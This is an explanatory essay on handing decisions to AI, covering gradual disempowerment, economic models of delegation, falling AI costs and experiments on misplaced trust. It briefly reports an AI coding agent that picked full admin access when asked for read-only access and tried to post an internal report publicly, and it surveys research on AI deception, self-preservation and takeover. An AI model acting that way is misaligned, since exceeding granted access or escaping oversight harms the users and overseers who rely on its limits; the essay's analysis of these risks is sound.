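# Delegating hard problems to AI and whether humanity still decides its own future

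## What it means to delegate a decision and to become a passenger

Delegation means having another agent solve a problem or make a decision on one's behalf. Patients delegate to surgeons, shareholders to managers and voters to parliaments. Over the past few years people have also begun to delegate to artificial intelligence (AI), in particular to general-purpose systems that can write, program, plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many of the problems they hand over are very hard for people, such as proving theorems or predicting the structure of proteins. Researchers who study the risks of AI ask whether people will hand over easier decisions as well, and whether humanity could end up living, perhaps comfortably, with choices it no longer makes.

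Nobody counts delegated decisions, and the closest figures measure how many businesses use AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that 22% of US businesses used AI in August 2026. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share was 42%, up from 33% in January. Some of the businesses counted only use a chatbot to polish emails, so the share that delegates decisions to AI is probably much smaller.

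### Five parts of a decision

A person or institution can delegate one part of a decision and keep the rest. Suppose a city council uses an AI system for transport planning. The council could hand over five things, each separately from the others.

| Part of the decision | The council keeps it | The council hands it over |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Councillors vote that every district should be within 40 minutes of the hospital | The council asks for "better transport", and the system's output fixes what counts as better |
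| Finding the options | City engineers draw up rival networks | The system generates thousands of networks and puts forward three |
| Choosing | Councillors debate the plans and vote | The plan with the top score takes effect unless someone objects |
| Checking the result | Staff ride the buses, count passengers and compare the figures with the goal | The system that produced the plan also produces the figures on how well it works |
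| Taking the decision back | The city has the planners, the data and the contract terms it needs to return to a plan of its own | Nobody at city hall can draw up a timetable any more |

Other fields divide decisions in much the same way. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked why large corporations survive although their managers do not bear most of the gains and losses from their decisions. They split a decision into initiation (proposing what to do), ratification (choosing among the proposals), implementation and monitoring. They argued that such organisations survive because the people who initiate and implement a decision are not the ones who ratify and monitor it. On this account, it is neither odd nor reckless to let an AI system draft and run the bus plan, provided that somebody else approves and audits it.

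Their scheme has no steps for setting the goal or taking the decision back. A firm can perhaps do without them, because the owners' interest in their returns supplies the goal, and a shareholder who dislikes the way a large corporation is run can sell the shares. But the residents of a city disagree about what buses are for, and they have no shares to sell. A scheme for self-government therefore needs to include both steps explicitly.

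Each part can also be delegated to a greater or lesser degree. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of an automated system into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. It holds that designers can automate each of these to any level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the city, engineers might sketch the main corridors and let the system fill in the timetables.

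People can hand goal-setting to an AI system without meaning to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a classification of control by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows orders to the letter. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to them, and under intention-based control, it works from a model of what people probably want. Under delegated control, it acts on what it predicts people would approve, without waiting for a command. Yampolskiy considers literal obedience unsafe. If a council ordered a system to minimise the average journey time, for example, the system might drop every stop in the thinly populated suburbs. But giving the system latitude to avoid such blunders also moves some of the goal-setting from the council to the system. In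 Yampolskiy's view, the far end of this range is loss of control. Useful help seems to require some transfer of this kind, and the practical question is how much.

A council can lose the ability to take back a decision it has delegated without giving that ability to anyone else. This happens when its planners retire and it does not replace them.

### Delegation, deference and authority

A council that asks an AI for a timetable and has its engineers test the result has delegated. It also defers if it adopts the timetable untested, whether because nobody can test it or because last year's was fine and everyone is busy. Deference means accepting an AI's judgment without being able to check it, or without trying to. It can also occur without delegation. A planner who officially still draws up the timetable but copies whatever the system suggests is deferring, even though nothing has been formally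 delegated.

This is one way to keep formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, while losing real authority, the actual influence over the outcome. Economists use the distinction to describe firms, where a boss may sign off on a decision that a better-informed subordinate has in effect made. The council has formal authority as long as its vote makes a plan lawful, but its real authority depends on whether it could vote the other way for its own reasons and whether that would change anything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for passing tasks among people and AI agents, warns of the same gap in long chains of agents, where a person may retain nominal authority over a task but have no moral connection to the result.

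Human agency is people's capacity, individually or together, to shape their future by their own choices. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how far AI assistants support agency, uses a definition for individuals, the capacity "to willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment". Collective agency matters more for the bus network, since no resident decides alone where a line runs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as one component of autonomy, alongside authenticity, which means that people's values and motives are their own and do not come from manipulation or deception. A council could keep all its votes and still lose some authenticity if its understanding of what a bus network can do came entirely from the forecasts and summaries of the system it was supposed to direct.

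The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts published AI risks into 24 types, also defines this loss. Its "loss of human agency and autonomy" category covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems, and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control and autonomy. As a result, people may feel disempowered, become unable to shape a fulfilling life, or grow mentally weaker. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this definition in a survey of 272 experts. The definition is sensible for collecting reports of harm, but it is too broad for studying whether delegation leads to a loss of agency, because it counts delegating key decisions as part of the loss. A city that hands over its bus plan and could take it back tomorrow might already qualify. Answering the question requires defining delegation and loss of agency separately.

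### The passenger condition

*The Essays*, Imagining the Digital Future's collection of expert essays on life with AI, includes a chapter warning that people who trade independence for convenience may become "passive passengers in our own lives". A passenger in this sense may be well looked after but neither sets the destination nor can change it. Someone on a city bus is not a passenger in this sense, because they chose the bus and can get off at the next stop. We can test for the condition by asking who sets the destination, who could change it, and who understands the route.

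Setting the destination, in the city, means deciding what the network is for, without having to decide everything else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not guaranteed, and to achieve them reliably. It adds that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A council that no longer knows which street the number 14 bus takes may still decide whether buses matter more than parking.

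The power to change the destination has to be more than a legal right. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe meaningful agency as a practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. If cancelling the system would leave the city without buses for a year, the council has the legal right to change course but not the practical ability.

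Understanding the route matters less on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or grasping every component of an infrastructure, and few councillors have ever understood traffic signalling. But someone must understand enough to change course, which is the main reason understanding matters. If a council wants a different destination and no one can explain why the present plan looks as it does, the council cannot tell which changes would take the city there. A city that fails only this test is deferring, at some risk, while a city that neither sets the aim nor can change it is a passenger, even if a few of its engineers can explain every detail of the plan.

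The answer also depends on whose control is in question. Chin and colleagues point out that one group may be in control of a situation while another has lost it. The council, for example, may pass all three tests while the residents fail them. Humanity as a whole would be a passenger only if people had lost the power to set and change the direction of civilisation through any of their institutions. That loss could be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for cases where people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, and they state explicitly that delegation, dependence or a passing interruption of control does not qualify.

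### What the passenger condition is not

Disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, differs from extinction because it can coexist with survival and material prosperity. A city that has become a passenger might well have cheap fares, punctual buses and contented residents.

People can become passengers without AI seizing anything. Fear of losing control of machines goes back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Most of the recent work on it concerns what Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their control weakens. Bengio and colleagues cover the passive kind in a footnote and discuss some similar scenarios under the heading of human autonomy, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety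 Research Priorities* (2026) puts both kinds under one heading. When passive loss of control spreads slowly through the economy, culture and the state, researchers call it gradual disempowerment.

The distinction affects which evidence is relevant. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and from these judged loss of control "weakly plausible", but they excluded the passive and delegated routes. Evidence about whether AI systems deceive their overseers has little bearing on whether a council keeps employing planners.

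In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build good lives, and disenfranchisement, where humans lose their influence over the shape of civilisation. Bales notes that having power over someone does not always disempower them. A basketball coach, for example, gives the players orders all season, with their consent and for their benefit. Being a passenger is closest to disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Bales asks what would follow if AI systems took power for themselves, but people could also become disenfranchised through a long series of reasonable decisions to delegate.

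Disenfranchisement in this sense excludes rule by a few people using AI, since a dictator with a powerful AI is still a human being who sets the destination. The distinction affects the remedy, because residents can try to vote out, sue or overthrow a mayor who commands the system, but have no such person to remove when nobody commands it. The difference might still feel slight to most residents, who fail the tests either way.

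### Hard to solve and hard to judge

The problems people delegate to AI may be hard to solve, or their proposed solutions may be hard to judge. Assigning 300 buses and 900 drivers to a day's routes is hard to solve because the number of possible rosters is astronomical. A finished roster is fairly easy to judge. A clerk can confirm that every run has a bus and a driver, that nobody works illegal hours and that the roster costs less than the present one, though it is harder to show that no cheaper roster exists. A tram line meant to serve the city of 2060 is easy to draw on a map but hard to judge. Decades after it opens, people may still be arguing about whether it was a good idea.

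The phrase "easier decisions" is therefore ambiguous, because a decision can be easier to make but harder to judge. Closing a little-used bus stop is a simpler problem than the roster, but no clerk can use a checklist to settle whether the closure is right. That depends on who uses the stop and how much their longer walk should count against everyone else's shorter ride. A council that lets the system close stops because it admires the rosters is much closer to deferring than it was with the rosters, which it had checked.

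### Whether delegation spreads, whether it must, and whether that would be bad

Suppose the council does go from delegating rosters to delegating bus stops. Whether this is bad depends partly on values, and some writers think it isn't. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the literature on that subject, argues that handing decisions to AI could go very well if the AI is aligned, meaning it pursues what people want, and that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. It argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that aligned AI might even increase their effective control of events. Even if all of this is right, it doesn't help predict how far delegation will go.

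Whether delegation spreads from hard problems to easier ones is a question of fact. Records of what councils, firms and households hand over, and in what order, would help answer it, equally for people who welcome the result and people who dread it. The figures on business use can't replace such records because they don't show which decisions a firm handed over first.

The claim that delegation must spread is stronger still. Even if every city that delegated its rosters had gone on to delegate its bus stops, the next city might be able to refuse. One city that kept human planners in charge of its stops at a tolerable cost would count against the claim. Anyone who defends it has to explain why the council would delegate more. The obvious candidate is money, because planners draw salaries and the city has already paid for the system.

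## When handing over a decision pays, and why that reaches easier ones

Besides paying salaries to make its decisions, the council bears the losses from bad ones, such as empty buses and residents left at the stop. Economists who study delegation usually begin with these losses. Bengt Holmström set out the problem in work dating back to the 1970s, and Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, used a version of it to compare handing over a decision with only asking for advice.

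### The delegation model

Suppose the council must decide how many extra buses to run when a new hospital opens. The best number depends on things the council doesn't know, such as how many patients will drive. Its guess is right on average, but the best number varies around that guess with variance s², so s is roughly the size of a typical miss. In the model, the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the best number. If the council goes with its guess, the loss averages s². An AI system that knows the best number, but whose aim differs from the council's by b, misses by exactly b every time, so the loss is b². The council therefore does better by delegating when b² is smaller than s².

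The hospital is a hard problem, so we give it an s of 10. Suppose the system's designers cared a lot about crowding, so it always runs three more buses than the council would want, which makes b equal to 3. The council's average loss is 100 if it decides alone and 9 if it delegates, so it should delegate. The Saturday market shuttle is an easy problem with an s of 2. The average loss is 4 if the council decides alone and still 9 if it delegates, so it should keep the decision, even though the system also knows more about the shuttle.

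In this model the council hands over hard problems first because its own ignorance causes the largest losses there. The system doesn't have to be better at hard problems than at easy ones. The council should hand over the shuttle decision too once b falls below 2. If the designers bring b down to 1, delegating gives a loss of 1 on either problem, compared with 100 and 4 if the council decides for itself, so it does best to hand over both. The exact formula for the loss matters little, since the council would hand over the same problems at the same values of b if the loss were proportional to the miss instead of its square.

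The dividing line is where s equals b, so every reduction in b moves some easier problems across it. Better alignment may therefore not be enough to keep people in charge, because it makes each delegated decision safer and so gives the council a reason to delegate more of them.

### Advice, ceilings and vetoes

The council could also ask the system for a number and then decide for itself. If the system reported honestly and the council knew b, the council could subtract three buses and always get the right answer. Economists usually assume instead that an agent reports whatever serves its own aim. An agent that expects the council to subtract three has a reason to exaggerate by more than three. The council therefore can't trust a precise figure, and the agent can only convey something vague, such as "few" or "many". The table shows the average costs when every number within a range is equally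 likely to be the best one and the advice is as informative as this problem allows.

| Who decides | Hospital (s = 10) | Market shuttle (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The council alone | 100 | 4 |
| The council, advised by a system with b = 3 | 34 | 4 |
| A system with b = 3 | 9 | 9 |
| The council, advised by a system with b = 1 | 11.25 | 2 |
| A system with b = 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the hospital case, advice helps a good deal, but delegation helps more. Dessein found more generally that the person in charge prefers delegation to advice as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to their own uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Intuitively, an agent who expects a veto shapes its proposals to survive one, so they carry less information.

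It is unclear how far this applies to AI. If a system reported its findings frankly, advice would be much more valuable, and a veto much less harmful, than the table shows. The council would still need time to read the advice.

Holmström asked how much latitude to allow an agent, and limiting that latitude can make it worthwhile to delegate easy problems. Suppose the council lets the system with b = 3 choose any number of buses up to a ceiling. The best ceiling reduces the loss from delegating the hospital only from 9 to about 8. For the shuttle, it reduces the loss from 9 to 3.8, slightly less than the loss of 4 if the council decides alone. But the shuttle's ceiling is barely above the council's own guess, so the system can do little except cut the service when demand is very low. Dessein identified a different compromise, in which the person in charge does best to hand control to an intermediary.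 In the city, this might be a transport chief whose aims lie between the council's and the system's.

All of this assumes the agent's knowledge is fixed. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, a later paper in the same tradition, lets the expert choose what to learn. An expert who controls the decision finds out which action suits the expert best and takes it. An expert who can only advise knows that the decision maker will discount self-serving advice, which under some conditions makes it worthwhile to gather information that is equally useful to both. By this reasoning, a planning system with full control of the buses might learn a lot about crowding but very little about what residents can afford.

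The simple comparison also ignores the cost of making the decision. When the council decides, its staff spend time on the question, and when the system decides, the city pays for computing. On the shuttle, a system with b = 3 does worse than the council by 5. If the staff time is worth over 5 more than the computing, the city still gains by delegating, even though the decision is worse. Cheaper AI can therefore make it worthwhile to delegate easy problems even if the system's aims don't improve.

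### Why people might keep the easy problems

The best economic argument that people will keep solving easy problems is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain why a country may gain by importing goods it could make more efficiently itself. Suppose an hour of AI work solves 10 hard problems or 20 easy ones, and an hour of human work solves 0.1 hard problems or 4 easy ones. AI is then 100 times as productive as people on hard problems but only five times as productive on easy ones, so there may be a gain from leaving the easy ones to people.

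But AI can't spend the same hour on both easy and hard problems. The city gives up half a hard solution for each easy problem AI solves, but only a fortieth of one for each easy problem a person solves. If the city moves one AI hour from easy problems to hard ones, it gains 10 hard solutions and loses 20 easy ones. People can replace those 20 by moving five hours from hard problems to easy ones, which loses half a hard solution. The city ends up with 9.5 more hard solutions and the same number of easy ones.

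This works while AI hours are scarce. Once the city can buy as many as it likes, it can use AI on easy problems without taking hours from hard ones, so it only has to compare the cost of AI with the cost of people. An AI hour does the work of five human hours on easy problems and 100 on hard ones. If a planner costs $40 an hour, AI is cheaper for easy problems when it costs less than $200 an hour, and for hard problems when it costs less than $4,000. Between those two prices, people keep the easy problems. Once the price falls below $200, a 20-fold drop from $4,000, AI is cheaper for both.

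### How fast AI is getting cheaper

A 20-fold fall in price may not take long. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 model. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. At 13-fold a year, the price of our AI hour would drop from $4,000 to $200 in about 14 months.

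How fast the cost of using AI falls depends on the kind of task and on how long AI has been able to do it. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost falls 16 to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7 to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. When AI first reaches a level of performance, the cost of that level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. At the slower rate, people would keep handling the easy problems themselves for almost two years.

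Other ways of measuring how fast prices fall give very different answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. With the methods that statistical agencies apply to software, they fell by only about 10% a year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models process so much more text for each answer. The range in our example would take about 4 years to close at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate and 30 years at the statistical agencies' rate. If the price per task really has stopped falling, the range would never close.

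The figures probably disagree partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a fixed standard, while Zhu's price per task reflects what buyers pay as they move to newer models that do more work on each answer. A council with an easy problem can use a model that meets last year's standard and pay this year's price, so Roodman and Bye's figure seems the better guide to easy problems. A buyer who needs the best available model for a hard problem may see little saving. Neither measure covers the whole cost of a decision. Someone may still have to gather the facts and sign off the result, and the price of that person's time does not fall 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye also call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

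The scarcity of AI hours may not last either. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. With the most capable models, they could work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and with more efficient models, as many as 8 billion. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Delays in building data centres could hold this back, and Li and Bye don't know whether there will be enough demand for them. If there isn't, the surplus of agents should push prices down and bring AI to easy problems sooner.

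However, an hour of an agent's work is not the same as an hour of a good employee's. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted some of the group's real work tasks, and none met its standard for employees. In our example's terms, AI may still solve fewer than 20 easy problems an hour in some workplaces, which would lower the price at which it becomes worthwhile.

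### When the easy part holds up the rest

Most projects include both hard and easy problems, so delegating the hard ones to AI makes the easy ones a larger share of the total time. If a project needs 100 hours, 80 of them on hard problems, and AI does the hard part 100 times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 0.8 and the project takes 20.8 hours. People still spend 20 hours on the easy part, but that is now 96% of the total, up from 20%.

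Further progress on the hard part would save almost no time. Even if AI did it instantly, the project would still take 20 hours. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If the AI also did the easy part, at five times human speed as in the earlier example, the project would take 4.8 hours. A manager who wants to save more time can therefore look only to the easy part, and the longer wait is harder to defend when a rival has already delegated that part.

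The city could also relieve this pressure without delegating to AI. It could put five people on the easy part and finish it in 4 hours, if the work divides neatly and it can find the people. Or it could decide that 20.8 hours is quick enough, since the project used to take 100.

How the easy hours are used matters more than how many there are. In a new bus plan, the hard hours go on designing networks and rosters, while many of the easy ones go on asking residents what they want, debating the shortlist and riding the buses to see whether the plan works. Through these easy steps, the council sets the goal, chooses a plan and checks the result. They may need no special skill, and they took up a tolerable fifth of the time when the engineers needed 80 hours. Once the engineering takes less than an hour, a public consultation can look like the only thing delaying the new buses. If the council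 then hands over the easy part to save time, it gives up most of its say over the plan.

### Which work stays human in economic models

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, study how AI would change who does what across an economy. They build on a model of firms as knowledge hierarchies, in which less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt every problem first, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help with the problems the workers can't solve. If each request for help takes a solver half of a working period and the workers can solve 80% of problems alone, one solver can support ten workers.

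Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. "Basic" AI, which knows about as much as a worker, moves people out of routine work and into problem solving. "Advanced" AI, which knows as much as a solver, takes over difficult problems and moves some of the former solvers down into routine work. Their evidence from practice mostly fits the basic case. In a 2022 survey, for example, merger lawyers reported that AI had taken over document review and left junior lawyers with more complex work. AI that can prove difficult theorems looks closer to the advanced case, at least in mathematics, and in that case the easy problems do stay with people.

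People keep the easier problems only while there is more work than people and AI together can do. In an extension of the model, computing power grows to exceed the supply of work, and everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The most knowledgeable people keep their jobs by handling the problems that AI cannot solve, so humans would be left with the hardest problems instead of the easier ones that comparative advantage gave them.

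A society could allow AI to advise people but forbid it to work on its own. In Ide and Talamàs's model, this tends to benefit the least knowledgeable people most, because AI then helps them without competing for their work. It also lowers total output, though voters might accept that to keep routine work with people.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, to an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as the ability to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing. Restrepo assumes that the supply of computing keeps growing, and divides work by whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price will rise without limit. Supplementary work, such as arts and crafts or hospitality, can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. The main result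 is that computing eventually does all of the bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

This is consistent with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. People still specialize in easy problems, but once AI hours are plentiful, they can't supply all the easy solutions needed. Suppose every project needs one hard solution and one easy one, and people have 1,000 hours to give. They can supply 4,000 easy solutions, and AI can supply the 4,000 matching hard ones in 400 hours. Beyond that point, AI has to supply both, because another hard solution is useless without another easy one. With 10,000 AI hours, the economy completes 68,000 projects. People still supply their 4,000 easy solutions, but these are now only 6% of the easy solutions used, and AI supplies the rest along with all the hard ones.

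Restrepo gives decision making as an example of bottleneck work and judicial work as an example of supplementary work. These are only illustrations, but they suggest that a decision's difficulty may have little to do with whether people keep making it. Judges might keep deciding court cases because growth doesn't depend on having more verdicts, while routine logistics decisions would not stay with people. Even supplementary work stays with people only as long as their pay is below the cost of the computing that could replace them. Restrepo expects total wages to be higher than before AGI, provided that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, but expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but Restrepo writes that in the AGI economy "we would not be missed".

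Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, accept much of the framework but see more obstacles. Some work is valued because a human does it. People watch athletes, for example, because they care about human struggle and achievement. Automation can also be possible long before it is worth the money. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already perform, human labour would stay cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If the cost instead fell 13-fold a year, it would fall as far in about five and a half years as it would in 20 years of halving, but only if the whole cost of automation fell as fast as the price of a benchmark score.

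Two other accounts also suggest that a sudden change is less likely. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that the transformation depends on when AI agents can coordinate with one another as well as on how skilled each agent is. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects jobs to change radically but argues that no single laboratory milestone will put everyone out of work. Even if the change is slow, people could still hand over a great many easy decisions to AI.

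Both formal models largely leave out who sets the goal. Ide and Talamàs state that theirs does not explain where the opportunities for production come from. In Restrepo's, a single fixed formula turns work into valuable output, so what counts as valuable is settled before the AI begins. An economy could therefore fit either model exactly whether people had full control over its direction or none.

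### What the delegation model leaves out

The delegation model covers only the quality of the outcome. If people also value deciding for themselves, that is a reason not to delegate, and it matters most for easy problems, where delegating gains less. With b = 1, the council gains 99 by delegating the hospital but only 3 by delegating the shuttle, so even a modest value placed on deciding would lead it to keep the shuttle decision for itself.

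The model also covers only one decision at a time. If 10,000 cities each faced a decision like the shuttle, human planners would typically miss by two buses, some too high and some too low. If their errors were independent, most would cancel, and the planners as a group would end up about 200 buses out. An AI system with b = 1 would make a smaller error in each city, but always in the same direction, so together the cities would run 10,000 buses too many. This is a realistic concern because many organisations rely on the same few models. Ide and Talamàs cite a survey of around 100 large companies in which 94% used existing general-purpose models and only 6% were building their own. Human planners share errors too, since they attend the same schools and follow the same fashions. And once somebody notices a shared error in an AI system, a single correction can fix it everywhere.

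The most serious omission is probably that the council may not know b. Suppose it thinks the system is very likely well aligned, with b = 1, but sees a 1 in 20 chance that b is 12. The average squared gap is then 8.15, mostly because of the rare large error. The council should therefore keep the shuttle, where its own guess has an average squared error of 4, but still delegate the hospital, where that figure is 100. Comparing the average gap of 1.55 with the shuttle's s of 2 would wrongly suggest delegating the shuttle too. Uncertainty about the system's aims thus does more to keep easy decisions in human hands than hard ones, as long as people take it into account. They may not, just as they may overestimate how much time AI saves them. The council can learn something about b by checking the system's work, but the rosters, the easiest part to check, reveal very little about b for bus stops.

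## How trust spreads from hard tasks to easy ones

Many councillors might reason that if the system can produce rosters, it can surely decide whether to close a bus stop. People who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easier one. The same inference is less reliable for AI, and it may not be the main reason people use AI for easy tasks. In one recent experiment, people used AI more often for trivial tasks because they had just used it for others.

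### The ability model

Suppose each planner has a single level of ability, each task has a single level of difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them. Designers of school tests often use this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A planner whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Its chance of success is 95% if its ability is 3 points above the difficulty and 5% if it is 3 points below.

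Suppose the council hires a planner who is equally likely to be strong (ability 3) or weak (ability 0). Tasks are either hard (difficulty 3) or easy (difficulty 0). A strong planner solves 50% of hard tasks and 95% of easy ones, while a weak planner solves 5% of hard tasks and 50% of easy ones. The table shows what the council should expect after seeing the planner attempt one task.

| What the council has seen | Chance that the planner is strong | Expected success on an easy task | Expected success on a hard task |
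|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| Success on a hard task | 91% | 91% | 46% |
| Success on an easy task | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Failure on a hard task | 34% | 66% | 20% |
| Failure on an easy task | 9% | 54% | 9% |

The council learns a lot about a planner from a success on a hard task, because weak planners rarely manage one, and just as much from a failure on an easy task, because strong planners rarely fail one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use a more general version of this reasoning, which they call the ability model.

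The model works well for judging people because people mostly find the same things hard. Anyone who can optimise a roster learned to add long before. But the model can mislead even when applied to people. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of a listener who takes a foreign speaker's basic grammar mistakes as a sign of poor education, when those mistakes are basic only for someone who grew up with the language.

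### Uneven capability

AI succeeds at some tasks people find hard and fails at some they find easy. Researchers call this uneven capability, or the jagged frontier. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed a business school course in operations management but miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

AI systems have improved greatly since then, but they still make some surprisingly basic errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes mistakes by the company's own software agent that an automatic check blocked. When someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. When an upload to an internal drive failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A new employee would probably have avoided both errors. Anthropic picked these examples to show that the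 check works, so they don't show how often such errors happen. But every model failed Epoch AI's workplace test, which also suggests that being able to prove theorems doesn't guarantee competence at ordinary work.

Suppose that deciding whether to close a bus stop has a difficulty of 0 for a person but 4 for the system, perhaps because the relevant facts about the neighbourhood aren't in any database. A system with an ability of 3 would get it right only 27% of the time, but a council that went by human difficulty would expect it to be right 95% of the time. Dreyfuss and Raux use the term projection for people's assumption that what is hard or easy for them is hard or easy for AI. In their model, the difficulty people perceive is a weighted average of human difficulty and AI difficulty. Even a council that gave the two equal weight would put the difficulty at 2 and expect 73%.

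### Tests of projection

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for AI was unrelated to their difficulty for people. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model, solved 82% of them, while the average adult in their sample solved 67%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, a pattern that no human test-taker showed.

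They then paid 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do. On average, participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they trusted it too much on the easy ones and too little on the hard ones. Seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem raised their expectations more than seeing it solve an easy one, and seeing it fail on an easy problem lowered them more than seeing it fail on a hard one, as the ability model predicts.

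However, this part of the experiment doesn't show trust spreading from hard problems to easy ones. After seeing one result, people always had to predict ChatGPT's answer to one of the hardest problems. Dreyfuss and Raux avoided easy mathematics problems here because people expected almost perfect results on them before they had seen the AI do anything, which left little room for trust to rise.

A second experiment comes closer to the council's situation. Dreyfuss and Raux chose easy problems, which people solved 78% of the time, and hard ones, which people solved 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of each kind, so the best policy was to use it only for the hard problems. Each of 117 participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times, learning after each choice whether their pick had succeeded, and then settled on a policy. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot,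 34% of participants gave it both kinds of problem and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", 15% gave it both and 73% found the best policy.

The ability model explains the mistake. If there is only one kind of ability, an AI that beats people at hard problems must beat them at easy ones too. Even after so much feedback, a third of one group still made this mistake, although most people in both groups did not.

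Projection can also keep people away from useful AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents equally useless answers from Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot. Some were mistakes a person might make. A person asked which car seat to buy, for example, is more likely to explain where to install it than to give advice on baby food. After seeing the more human mistakes, 49% of parents asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% after the stranger ones. Yet most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so a strange mistake was not strong evidence that the chatbot was bad.

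Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that projection first delays the adoption of AI and then leads people to overuse it. Odd mistakes put people off at first, but once AI succeeds at hard tasks, people also give it easy tasks that they would do better themselves. A council like this might resist the planning system for years and then hand over the rosters and the bus stops at the same time.

### From one answer to the next

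People don't generalise from every success. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people who have seen a model's answer to one question judge whether it will answer another correctly, which they call the human generalisation function. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other.

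Vafa and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the judgments and estimated a 46% chance that a belief would change after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. This suggests that distrust spreads more easily than trust.

Vafa and colleagues also explain how a better AI can lead to worse results. One model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users of the first model soon learn to give it only arithmetic. Users of the second see it solve advanced problems, assume it can solve the simpler ones, and get wrong answers.

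They found signs of this in eight real models. When wrongly trusting a model and wrongly rejecting it counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable model, matched people's expectations best. It matched them worst for cautious users, who would rely on a model only if they were 99% sure of it, though the differences were small. All of these models are now old, so the results are better evidence of how people reason than of how well people would predict a current system's performance.

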